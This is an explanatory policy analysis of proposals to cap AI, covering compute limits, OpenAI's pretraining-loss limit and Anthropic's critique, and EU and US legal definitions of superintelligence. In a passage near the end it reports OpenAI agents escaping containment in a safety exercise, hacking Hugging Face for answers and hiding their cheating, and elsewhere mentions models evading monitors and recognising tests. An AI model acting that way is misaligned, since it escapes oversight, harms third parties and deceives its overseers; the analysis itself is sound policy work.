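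### The price in useful AI

The draft would do little harm to people who want to keep using the AI they already have. A 70-billion-parameter model could be trained on about 240 billion new tokens within the 10²³ FLOP limit, since training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. That should be plenty to keep its knowledge up to date. But nobody could train a stronger general-purpose successor, even one well short of superintelligence, and the restrictions might last for decades.

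Scher and colleagues accept this drawback, along with losses to industry, possible leaks of secrets and the end of America's lead in AI. They also admit that a government could abuse the power to track researchers, though they think superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. Their case rests on the risk of extinction, and they argue that even a 10% chance would justify these drawbacks. Someone who thought the chance was one in 10,000, or expected better models to save many lives, could reasonably prefer a higher cap.

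### What the Claude models imply for counting chips

The treaty's cap is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10²⁶ are not evidence that a frontier model fits under it. But they do affect estimates of how many chips a secret project would need. At the slower speed in the table, 10,000 H100s take nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶. If better algorithms reduced the requirement to 10²⁵, 1,000 chips could finish in the same time. According to the paper, intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but it is unclear whether anyone would find one with 1,000.

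The cap would not stay effective either if research continued. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in about four years if the compute needed fell threefold each year, or in about thirteen months if it fell sixtyfold each year. Anthropic says some of its models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the real times could be shorter.

backslashN gave Plan A as an example of a proposal that relies on verifying compute. Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, assuming that every cluster able to exploit them was monitored. The MIRI treaty is less exposed because it would try to prevent such advances, but it cannot undo those that companies have already made. Barnett had described the problem months before Anthropic's disclosure, and *The Closing Window* proposes lowering the cap, monitoring smaller clusters and restricting research. Barnett concedes that governing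 AI through compute would probably become infeasible if algorithms kept improving, for example once a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

Delay could also make the treaty harder to enforce. The draft lets existing models run because it was not obvious in August 2025 that they could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. A treaty signed now would leave far stronger models in use. If any of them could automate AI research, governments would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. Barnett considers monitoring use much harder, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

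## OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss, and Anthropic's reply

A fixed cap on training compute permits increasingly capable models as training methods improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed instead to limit how well a model predicts text. Two developers whose models predict text equally well would be equally close to this limit, even if one used a tenth of the compute. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures and argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable.

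### Loss and perplexity

A language model fresh from pretraining reads some text and gives every possible next token a probability. To find out how good these predictions are, a tester takes text that the model did not train on, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities. L is the loss, or log-perplexity, and the perplexity is e^L. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

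Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The loss is (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.767, and the perplexity is e^0.767 ≈ 2.15. On average, the model is slightly less certain than if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The value of the loss depends on the base of the logarithm used to calculate it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains OpenAI's chart using natural logarithms, as above. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.904 is a perplexity of about 2.47, and a loss of 0.70 is about 2.01. With base-2 logarithms, a loss of 0.904 would be a perplexity of only 1.87. Small differences in loss matter more than they seem to. When the loss falls from 0.904 to 0.70, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token rises from about 40% to about 50%.

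### Pachocki's case for a common limit

A model that predicts text well can also compress it by giving shorter codes to the tokens it considers more likely. A model with a loss of 0.99 can compress text to about 1.43 bits per token, and one with a loss of 0.70 to about 1.01 bits. Pachocki argues that modern AI's intelligence comes mostly from training such a compressor on a huge amount of data, and that developers' other methods mainly harness it. On this view, surprising new abilities appear mainly when compression improves, so a regulator who wants to anticipate them should watch the loss.

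OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI has since reached a loss below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects current methods of auditing a model's behaviour to work less well in that range, and models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them.

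He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One example he gives of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on a further limit and milestone. Because a lower loss is better, crossing a limit means going below it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal in full.

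A loss limit has a practical advantage over a capability test because a developer can calculate the loss during training. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company could therefore see that a run was approaching the limit and stop it. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit would also account for better algorithms, at least those that improve pretraining. If a developer found a way to reach a loss of 0.70 with a third of the compute, a limit set at 0.70 would still apply.

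The reason for setting the first limit at 0.70 rather than 0.75 or 0.60 is much less clear. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting advanced AI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki has not yet proposed a number, and several defenders of the idea responded to objections from Davidmanheim and others by saying that it was not a specific proposal.

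### The faster fall in 2026

If developers want to stop before 0.70, they may have little time to agree on it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. They fitted two straight lines, which meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, a developer with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months, compared with 2.7 years at the old rate, and 0.68 in about six months, compared with 3.6 years.

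With so few models, the size of the change depends on how the lines are drawn. METR puts it at roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out text to test on.

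The LessWrong user gw offers a fairly ordinary alternative explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), pointing out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may then have caught up quickly by applying that research and using chips it had not been able to exploit before. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks any more dramatic theory has to be more convincing than this one.

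Anthropic's curve fits gw's account reasonably well. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. If OpenAI was catching up, the rate of 0.156 a year may not last. That would give negotiators more time, but they would be unwise to count on it, since Pachocki thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027.

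### Limits relative to people

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Pachocki's post the most important thing the company had published in a while. On 30 November he and Brockman followed it with an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want developers to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. The essay gives no numerical limit and doesn't name anyone who would enforce one.

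This limit differs from the ceilings in the previous sections because it would allow superintelligence. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and people's own abilities grow. Perplexity is an awkward way to express a limit relative to people, who are bad at predicting text one token at a time, so there is no human score to use as a baseline. A loss of 0.70 can be used to compare a model with GPT-4, but not with a good scientist.

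Altman linked Pachocki's idea to the White House accord on superintelligence, in which AI companies had already agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. He thought discussing perplexity could help with that. But agreeing to establish standards is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to stop training at a set limit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for companies to coordinate on pacing frontier AI. In an essay published the same day as Altman and Brockman's, he asked for a "speed limit" on development, mainly out of concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. Landymore reports two measures that Anthropic adopted on its own. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the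 model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Both measures slow development but don't set a level at which it has to stop, so a company could observe the 14-day wait for every model and still build a superintelligence.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss leaves out whatever a model gains from RL. To show how much that matters, he compared loss with a broader measure of ability.

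That measure is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a model gets a high score if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. The approach comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. A typical formula of this kind is

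expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1 and the model's ability is one unit higher, it should score 73%. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results together. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models connect the tests.

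Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and added its own benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation's work, the result covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the public and internal tests, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Kaplan's figures follow.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
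|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | similar for all three Sonnets | – | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | similar for all three Sonnets | – | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | similar for all three Sonnets | – | 140 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same or very similar base models. But OpenAI trained o1, a reasoning model, with much more RL, and it scores 15.5 points higher. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.89, they could not have built GPT-4.5 but could still have built o3, which scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

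Loss seems to be a fair guide to ability among models with similar later training, and a poor one otherwise. In the table, GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, beats GPT-4o by 10 points, as its lower loss would suggest. Kaplan's evidence is weaker because outsiders cannot recalculate scores from Anthropic's internal tests, but public data suggest the same thing. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score on Epoch's own index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and RL. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in those years. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

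In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching break in Epoch's index or its own. Techkoll reports a hypothesis from three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, that could explain this. Models may differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many tokens, for example to reason at length. Benchmark scores depend on both skills, but loss measures only the first. If the researchers are right, a regulator who followed loss alone would have missed the acceleration in 2024 and might have overestimated the one in 2026.

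### How a developer could shift the number

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make a model look less capable than it is, because the way they arrange training or format the test can change the loss. A limit would give them a reason to do this, whereas most benchmarks give them a reason to make their models look good. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

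A subtler version would be hard to notice. Suppose the lowest loss allowed is 0.70, a developer's model has a loss of 0.66, and commas make up 1% of the test text. The developer trains the model to give every comma a hundredth of the probability it otherwise would. That adds ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to the loss on each comma and 4.6 × 0.01 ≈ 0.046 to the average loss, which rises to about 0.706, within the limit. The model's knowledge of chemistry or hacking would be unchanged, and a little fine-tuning would restore its normal predictions for commas.

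An inspector who suspected this could do the fine-tuning first and then measure the loss. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial, but still thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives. But a developer could also game it in less obviously dishonest ways, such as moving much of the code in its training data from pretraining to a later stage. The inspector would then measure a higher loss on code, even though the finished model would be about as good at programming.

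Even honest developers would need to agree on what to count. Each company has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and shorter tokens are usually easier to predict. Take two models and a text of 12,000 characters:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Characters per token | 3 | 4 |
| Tokens in the text | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Total loss | 3,200 | 3,000 |
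| Loss per character | 0.267 | 0.25 |

Model A looks better per token, but model B predicts the text better. If the limit were 0.9 per token, only model A would break it. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. The same problem may affect OpenAI's curve, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this change.

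This is the easiest of the problems to fix, because developers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. They would also have to test their models on the same text. Each company uses its own text and code, so Kaplan warns that readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the values. OpenAI is unlikely to share its test text with competitors, because the text is part of its private codebase. An independent body could keep a secret collection of new text and run every company's base models on it.

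The choice of test text may matter less than critics feared. Some argued that testing on code, as OpenAI's curve does, exaggerates recent models' progress because those models train on more code. Ivanov measured open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and got much the same main result from each.

### What developers would do under a limit

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining loss would lead companies to put more effort into RL, which he thinks could be more dangerous. One plausible reason is that RL rewards a model for getting results, so the model can learn to get them in ways its developers did not intend.

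Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its base model's loss, corrected for differences between tokenizers. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. So about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%) did not need any improvement in loss. If the same held under a limit, developers would take roughly two years to make the gains they now make in one.

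Ivanov cautions that these results may not transfer to the leading closed models. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably work harder on everything else, which would make the slowdown smaller. On the other hand, some of the gains in open-weight models may come from distilling stronger models, and a limit that every company observed would leave fewer stronger models to distill. Halving the speed of progress might still be worthwhile, as Ivanov says, but it would not hold AI below any particular level.

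Pachocki could reply that RL mostly teaches models to use abilities they already have from pretraining. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training lets the model get at it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge. If so, the gains from RL at a fixed loss should eventually run out. Kaplan's figures cover too few models over too short a period to settle this. But they show o3 scoring 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, so the gains can be large before they run out, and an inspector who approved GPT-4o's base model would have learned little about o3.

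Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, added that a limit on finished models allows a company to keep improving its methods, so the company could move very quickly once the limit was lifted, and so could anyone who stole those methods. He prefers caps on compute or delays before deployment. By contrast, a METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a better basis for a limit than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

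### What a loss limit could specify

Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. In his reply four days later, Kaplan proposed to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and offered to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a related set of measures published in September, covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. In it, Anthropic also promises to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

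These measures are closer to what people fear than loss is, but it is harder to set a precise limit on them. Two evaluators might disagree about how much faster research would have gone without AI, and a model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding that ability. Even the capability index is imprecise. Epoch gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The frontier has risen by about 16.6 points a year on that index, so the interval spans about five months of progress.

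Two competent inspectors could agree on a loss to within a much smaller margin if they used a common text, corrected for tokenizers and had access to the base model. They could do so early enough to stop a training run, so a loss limit is a plausible rule for when pretraining has to pause. But they could learn almost nothing from the loss about what RL, scaffolds or longer reasoning might add to a model they had already approved. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the loss at all. He asks for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and most of the disagreement with Kaplan is about how much the limits would have to rely on those other measurements.

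The rule for lifting the limit needs to be just as precise. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, but he doesn't say how well it would have to work or who would decide. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If that is right, developers who agreed on a limit of 0.70 would have to either stay there for a long time or cross it on weak evidence.

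## Legal definitions of generality: the EU AI Act and the US bill to ban superintelligence

Training compute and pretraining loss are fairly easy to measure but do not reliably predict what a finished system can do. Lawmakers can instead describe in words the systems that worry them and leave inspectors and courts to apply the description. The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose models, which it regulates but does not cap. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence and defines it in this way.

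### How the EU defines a general-purpose model

Under the AI Act, a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition exempts models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. That exemption is workable in a law about products, but it would leave a gap in a capability ceiling, because a company might keep a dangerous model in its own laboratory and never sell it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* narrows the exemption slightly by treating a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for a process essential to a product or service for others.

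The Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range, or what counts as a single task. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission decided that a precise list of abilities was not feasible and chose a proxy. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text. It singled out language because models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because the Commission thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

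The figure of 10²³ comes from an explanatory passage in the Act, according to which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a billion-parameter model reaches the threshold after

10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens,

or about 17 trillion. The Commission had proposed a lower figure, but raised it because its examples of models below 10²³ all came from academic groups and other non-commercial researchers.

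A model can meet this criterion and still not be general-purpose. The guidelines give several examples of models that are too narrow despite being trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model that only transcribes speech meets the criterion because it generates text, but it is out of scope because it does only one task. Models that only sharpen images or write songs are out of scope for the same reason. A model that plays chess or video games, or forecasts the weather, does not meet the criterion because it generates none of the listed outputs. Another example is a sound-effects model that can produce speech but becomes inconsistent within a brief conversation, so it does not count as competent. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is still general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks.

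Two inspectors with the training records would therefore agree on whether a model meets the criterion, but could still disagree about whether it is general-purpose. A transcription model is an easy case. A model trained to answer questions about tax, insurance and employment law would be much harder, because one inspector might see a single task, answering customers, while another might see the work of three professions. The Commission accepts that it will have to assess cases individually, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. This uncertainty is tolerable when the consequence is a duty to write documentation, but would be less so if the consequence were a ban.

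The Act applies its most demanding rules to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model meets this standard if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can argue that the model is not that capable. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. This standard could not serve as a capability ceiling, because it rises whenever the leading models improve.

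### Who answers for a modified model

Fine-tuning another company's general-purpose model may give it abilities that the original developer never tested. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider of the new model, with legal duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data. The Commission set this threshold high so that most people who adapt models would have no extra duties.

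For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example, a third of the training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning like that in the earlier maths experiment, at 2% of the original compute, is far below the one-third threshold. DeepSeek turned its base model into R1, a reasoning model, with only about 27% of the compute it had already used on the base model. If another company had done the same work, it would have made a much stronger reasoner without becoming a provider under the guidelines.

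Modifiers do not always know how much compute the original developer used. For these cases, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fallback limit of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model at 2% of its training compute takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is well under the limit of 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a modifier who knows the original figure, but nearly four times the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for one who cannot find it, even though both produce the same model.

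### What the American bill would forbid

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published before the bill's text, gives two definitions of artificial superintelligence, and a system would need to meet only one. The first covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. The second covers a system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

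The wording of the first definition may have changed before the bill's introduction on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, describes one that beats people in most domains or tasks. Neither account mentions systems that someone could easily modify.

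Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that superintelligence usually means AI that goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. A ban on systems that "match or exceed" people would therefore cover AGI as well, while a ban on systems that exceed people in most domains might allow it.

The second definition resembles the one in MIRI's draft treaty, and no inspector could test for it directly. Its mention of undermining the US government makes it even harder to apply, because a system could seriously damage one government without coming close to disempowering humanity. MIRI's treaty would get around the testing problem by presuming that anyone who exceeded a compute limit was building the prohibited kind of system. The American bill also has a compute threshold, but for a different purpose. According to Stan,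 it would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and they include the capacity to:

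- "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- hack into computers
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, points out that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

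### Four systems under the two laws

The table applies both laws to a chess engine, a model that predicts protein structures, a current chatbot, and an open-weight model that is good only at programming but would match people at a broad range of work after one fine-tuning run. It uses the sponsors' wording for the American definition.

| System | General-purpose under the EU's AI Act? | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range? | Has a precursor trait? |
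|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No, even at 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| Protein-structure model | Probably not | No | Possibly, if it helps to design weapons |
| Current chatbot | Yes | Arguably | Yes, by the sponsors' own account |
| Open-weight programming model | Presumably, above 10²³ FLOP | Only through the modification clause | Possibly, if it can hack |

The chess engine is the only easy case, because it beats every human at just one game. A slightly broader system would be harder to classify. The Commission treats playing video games as a narrow set of tasks, but the US bill's definition covers "domains or tasks", so a prosecutor could argue that a system that beats people at fifty different games exceeds them at fifty tasks.

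Experts disagree about whether the latest version of AlphaFold is general-purpose, but the Commission's criterion makes that dispute less important, because a model that outputs protein structures does not generate language. The US bill's comparison with people would not ban it either, since it works in one domain. However, the bill's list of precursor traits puts its developer at risk. A tool that helps chemists design a medicine might also help someone design a toxin, and the bill would then ban it for a reason unrelated to generality. The developer could reply that a protein model's ability to help design toxins could never "lead to" superintelligence, but a court would have to decide whether that matters for a trait that Congress had put on the list. Casar told reporters that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, so he presumably does not want to ban such tools, but the bill would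 need clearer wording to protect them.

Whether the chatbot counts as superintelligent depends mostly on which people it is compared with. Suppose evaluators test it on 100 kinds of professional work, and it outperforms a typical adult at 80 of them, a typical member of the relevant profession at 55, and the best specialist at 20. If the law defines superintelligence as beating people at most tasks, the chatbot qualifies by the first two comparisons but not the third. If the law requires only a broad range of tasks, outperforming the best specialist at 20 might be enough.

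The Act and the US bill differ most in how they treat the open-weight model. The Commission presumes that the model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP, since code counts as text, but its publisher could argue that it is an exception because it can only program. Suppose the publisher wins, and a stranger then fine-tunes the model until it can do nearly anything. On a plain reading of the Act, the stranger has made a general-purpose model and is its provider. But the stranger could claim that the modifier rule exempts them because the fine-tuning used far less than a third of the original compute. If a court agreed, nobody would be responsible for the broader model. The American wording avoids this problem because it applies to the original model before anyone has modified it.

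### What the modification clause gains, and what it leaves open

Without the words "can easily be modified", a developer could lawfully stop training just short of the legal threshold, publish the weights and leave the last step to users. The finished model would be illegal, but by then thousands of people might have the weights and the means to make it. The clause puts the duty on the original developer, who still has a chance to prevent this. It would also rule out the defence that a model was trained to refuse dangerous requests, if users could easily undo that training.

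The drawback is that a developer has to predict what other people could do, and the word "easily" is little help. The figures below are for the 70-billion-parameter model, trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on the chips in the Commission's example.

| Modification | FLOP | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning at 2% of the original compute | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3 days |
| A run as large as the one that produced R1 | 8 × 10²³ | 19 days |
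| The EU's threshold of one-third | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 7 weeks |

All three runs would be easy for a large AI company, but even the smallest would take a student with one graphics card about eight years. A state intelligence service might have plenty of chips but lack suitable training data. The sponsors' summary does not specify whose resources count, or whether adding tools and memory without changing the weights is a modification. If it is, the clause would cover much more, since adding them often takes only some programming.

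Whether a model meets the bill's definition can also change after release. If researchers publish a fine-tuning method that needs a tenth of the compute, a model that was hard to modify becomes easy to modify, and a company running it may be deploying a superintelligence under the bill without having changed the model. Schlangen objects that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and the objection is strongest in this case. A developer could be prosecuted for misjudging a risk that depends on other people's future inventions, although recklessness would normally require that the developer knew of the risk and ignored it.

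Congress could make the clause much more precise by setting a compute limit. For example, it could count a modification as easy if a competent team could make it with published methods, using less than 5% of the original training compute. An inspector could then test a model by attempting the modification. A failed attempt would not prove that nobody else could succeed, but the developer would know what test its model had to pass. The EU's one-third rule shows that regulators can write such a threshold into guidance. A capability ceiling would need a much lower threshold, since modifications that use far less than a third of the original training compute can add a lot of ability.

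### The objection that the bill bans AI already in use

Schlangen mainly argues that if the bill's sponsors are right about today's models, the bill would outlaw what the leading companies are building now. When Sanders and Casar announced it, they warned that these models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits.

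There is good evidence that they are right. Their announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents also tried to hide their cheating, so the incident plausibly shows two traits, hacking and deception. On research, Schlangen cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. He allows that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill also covers systems that automate research, and it doesn't apply the word "greatly" to them.

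The sponsors could accept all of this and keep the bill as it is. They want to stop advanced development now, and Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. A definition that applied only to a finished superintelligence would take effect too late to prevent one. Casar also rejects letting companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to Cappelletti.

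This is a reasonable defence of a temporary pause, but the list of traits is a poor way to separate useful AI from dangerous AI. A model that can find security flaws for a bank can usually find them for a thief, and almost any fluent chatbot can deceive someone. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a strict reading of the traits could ban many systems far below the 10²⁵ threshold for the pause. Under the sponsors' plan, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but this would help only if developers can remove them reliably and leave the useful ones intact.

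Some groups that share the sponsors' fears want something narrower. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, and thought it might win Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which, as Schlangen notes, uses the term once and never defines it. A skinny bill would need one definition instead of several, but its drafters would still have to decide how much help from AI a human researcher may accept before the work counts as recursive self-improvement.

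### Limiting the speed instead

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. With a limit on growth, Congress would not have to define superintelligence or decide which humans a model has to match. Regulators would still need a common scale for measuring capabilities. The uncertainty in a single score on Epoch's index can span about five months of progress, so regulators could not reliably catch a developer that broke the limit for only a few months. The draft's growth limits also would not by themselves set a maximum level of capability, so a developer that obeyed them could keep advancing. At half the present speed, it would reach any given level in twice the time.

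## Medical AI built on general-purpose models: can task scope stay narrow?

The laws in the previous section are meant to cover systems that are too general. A developer could instead try to build systems that are each far better than people in only one field. Microsoft announced such a plan in November 2025 and called it "humanist superintelligence". Its leading example is medicine, where the company has since published strong results. Those results come from a product that only diagnoses patients, but the model inside it can do much more.

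### Suleyman's case

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that people would have to contain and align a self-improving superintelligence "constantly, in perpetuity", and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to do so. He says he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how they could. Until someone has one, he would rather build systems that have limited autonomy and are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific". He expects a series of these, each superhuman in its own field, to provide almost all the benefits of AI while posing "less severe alignment or containment challenges".

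*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman acknowledges that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster as a result.

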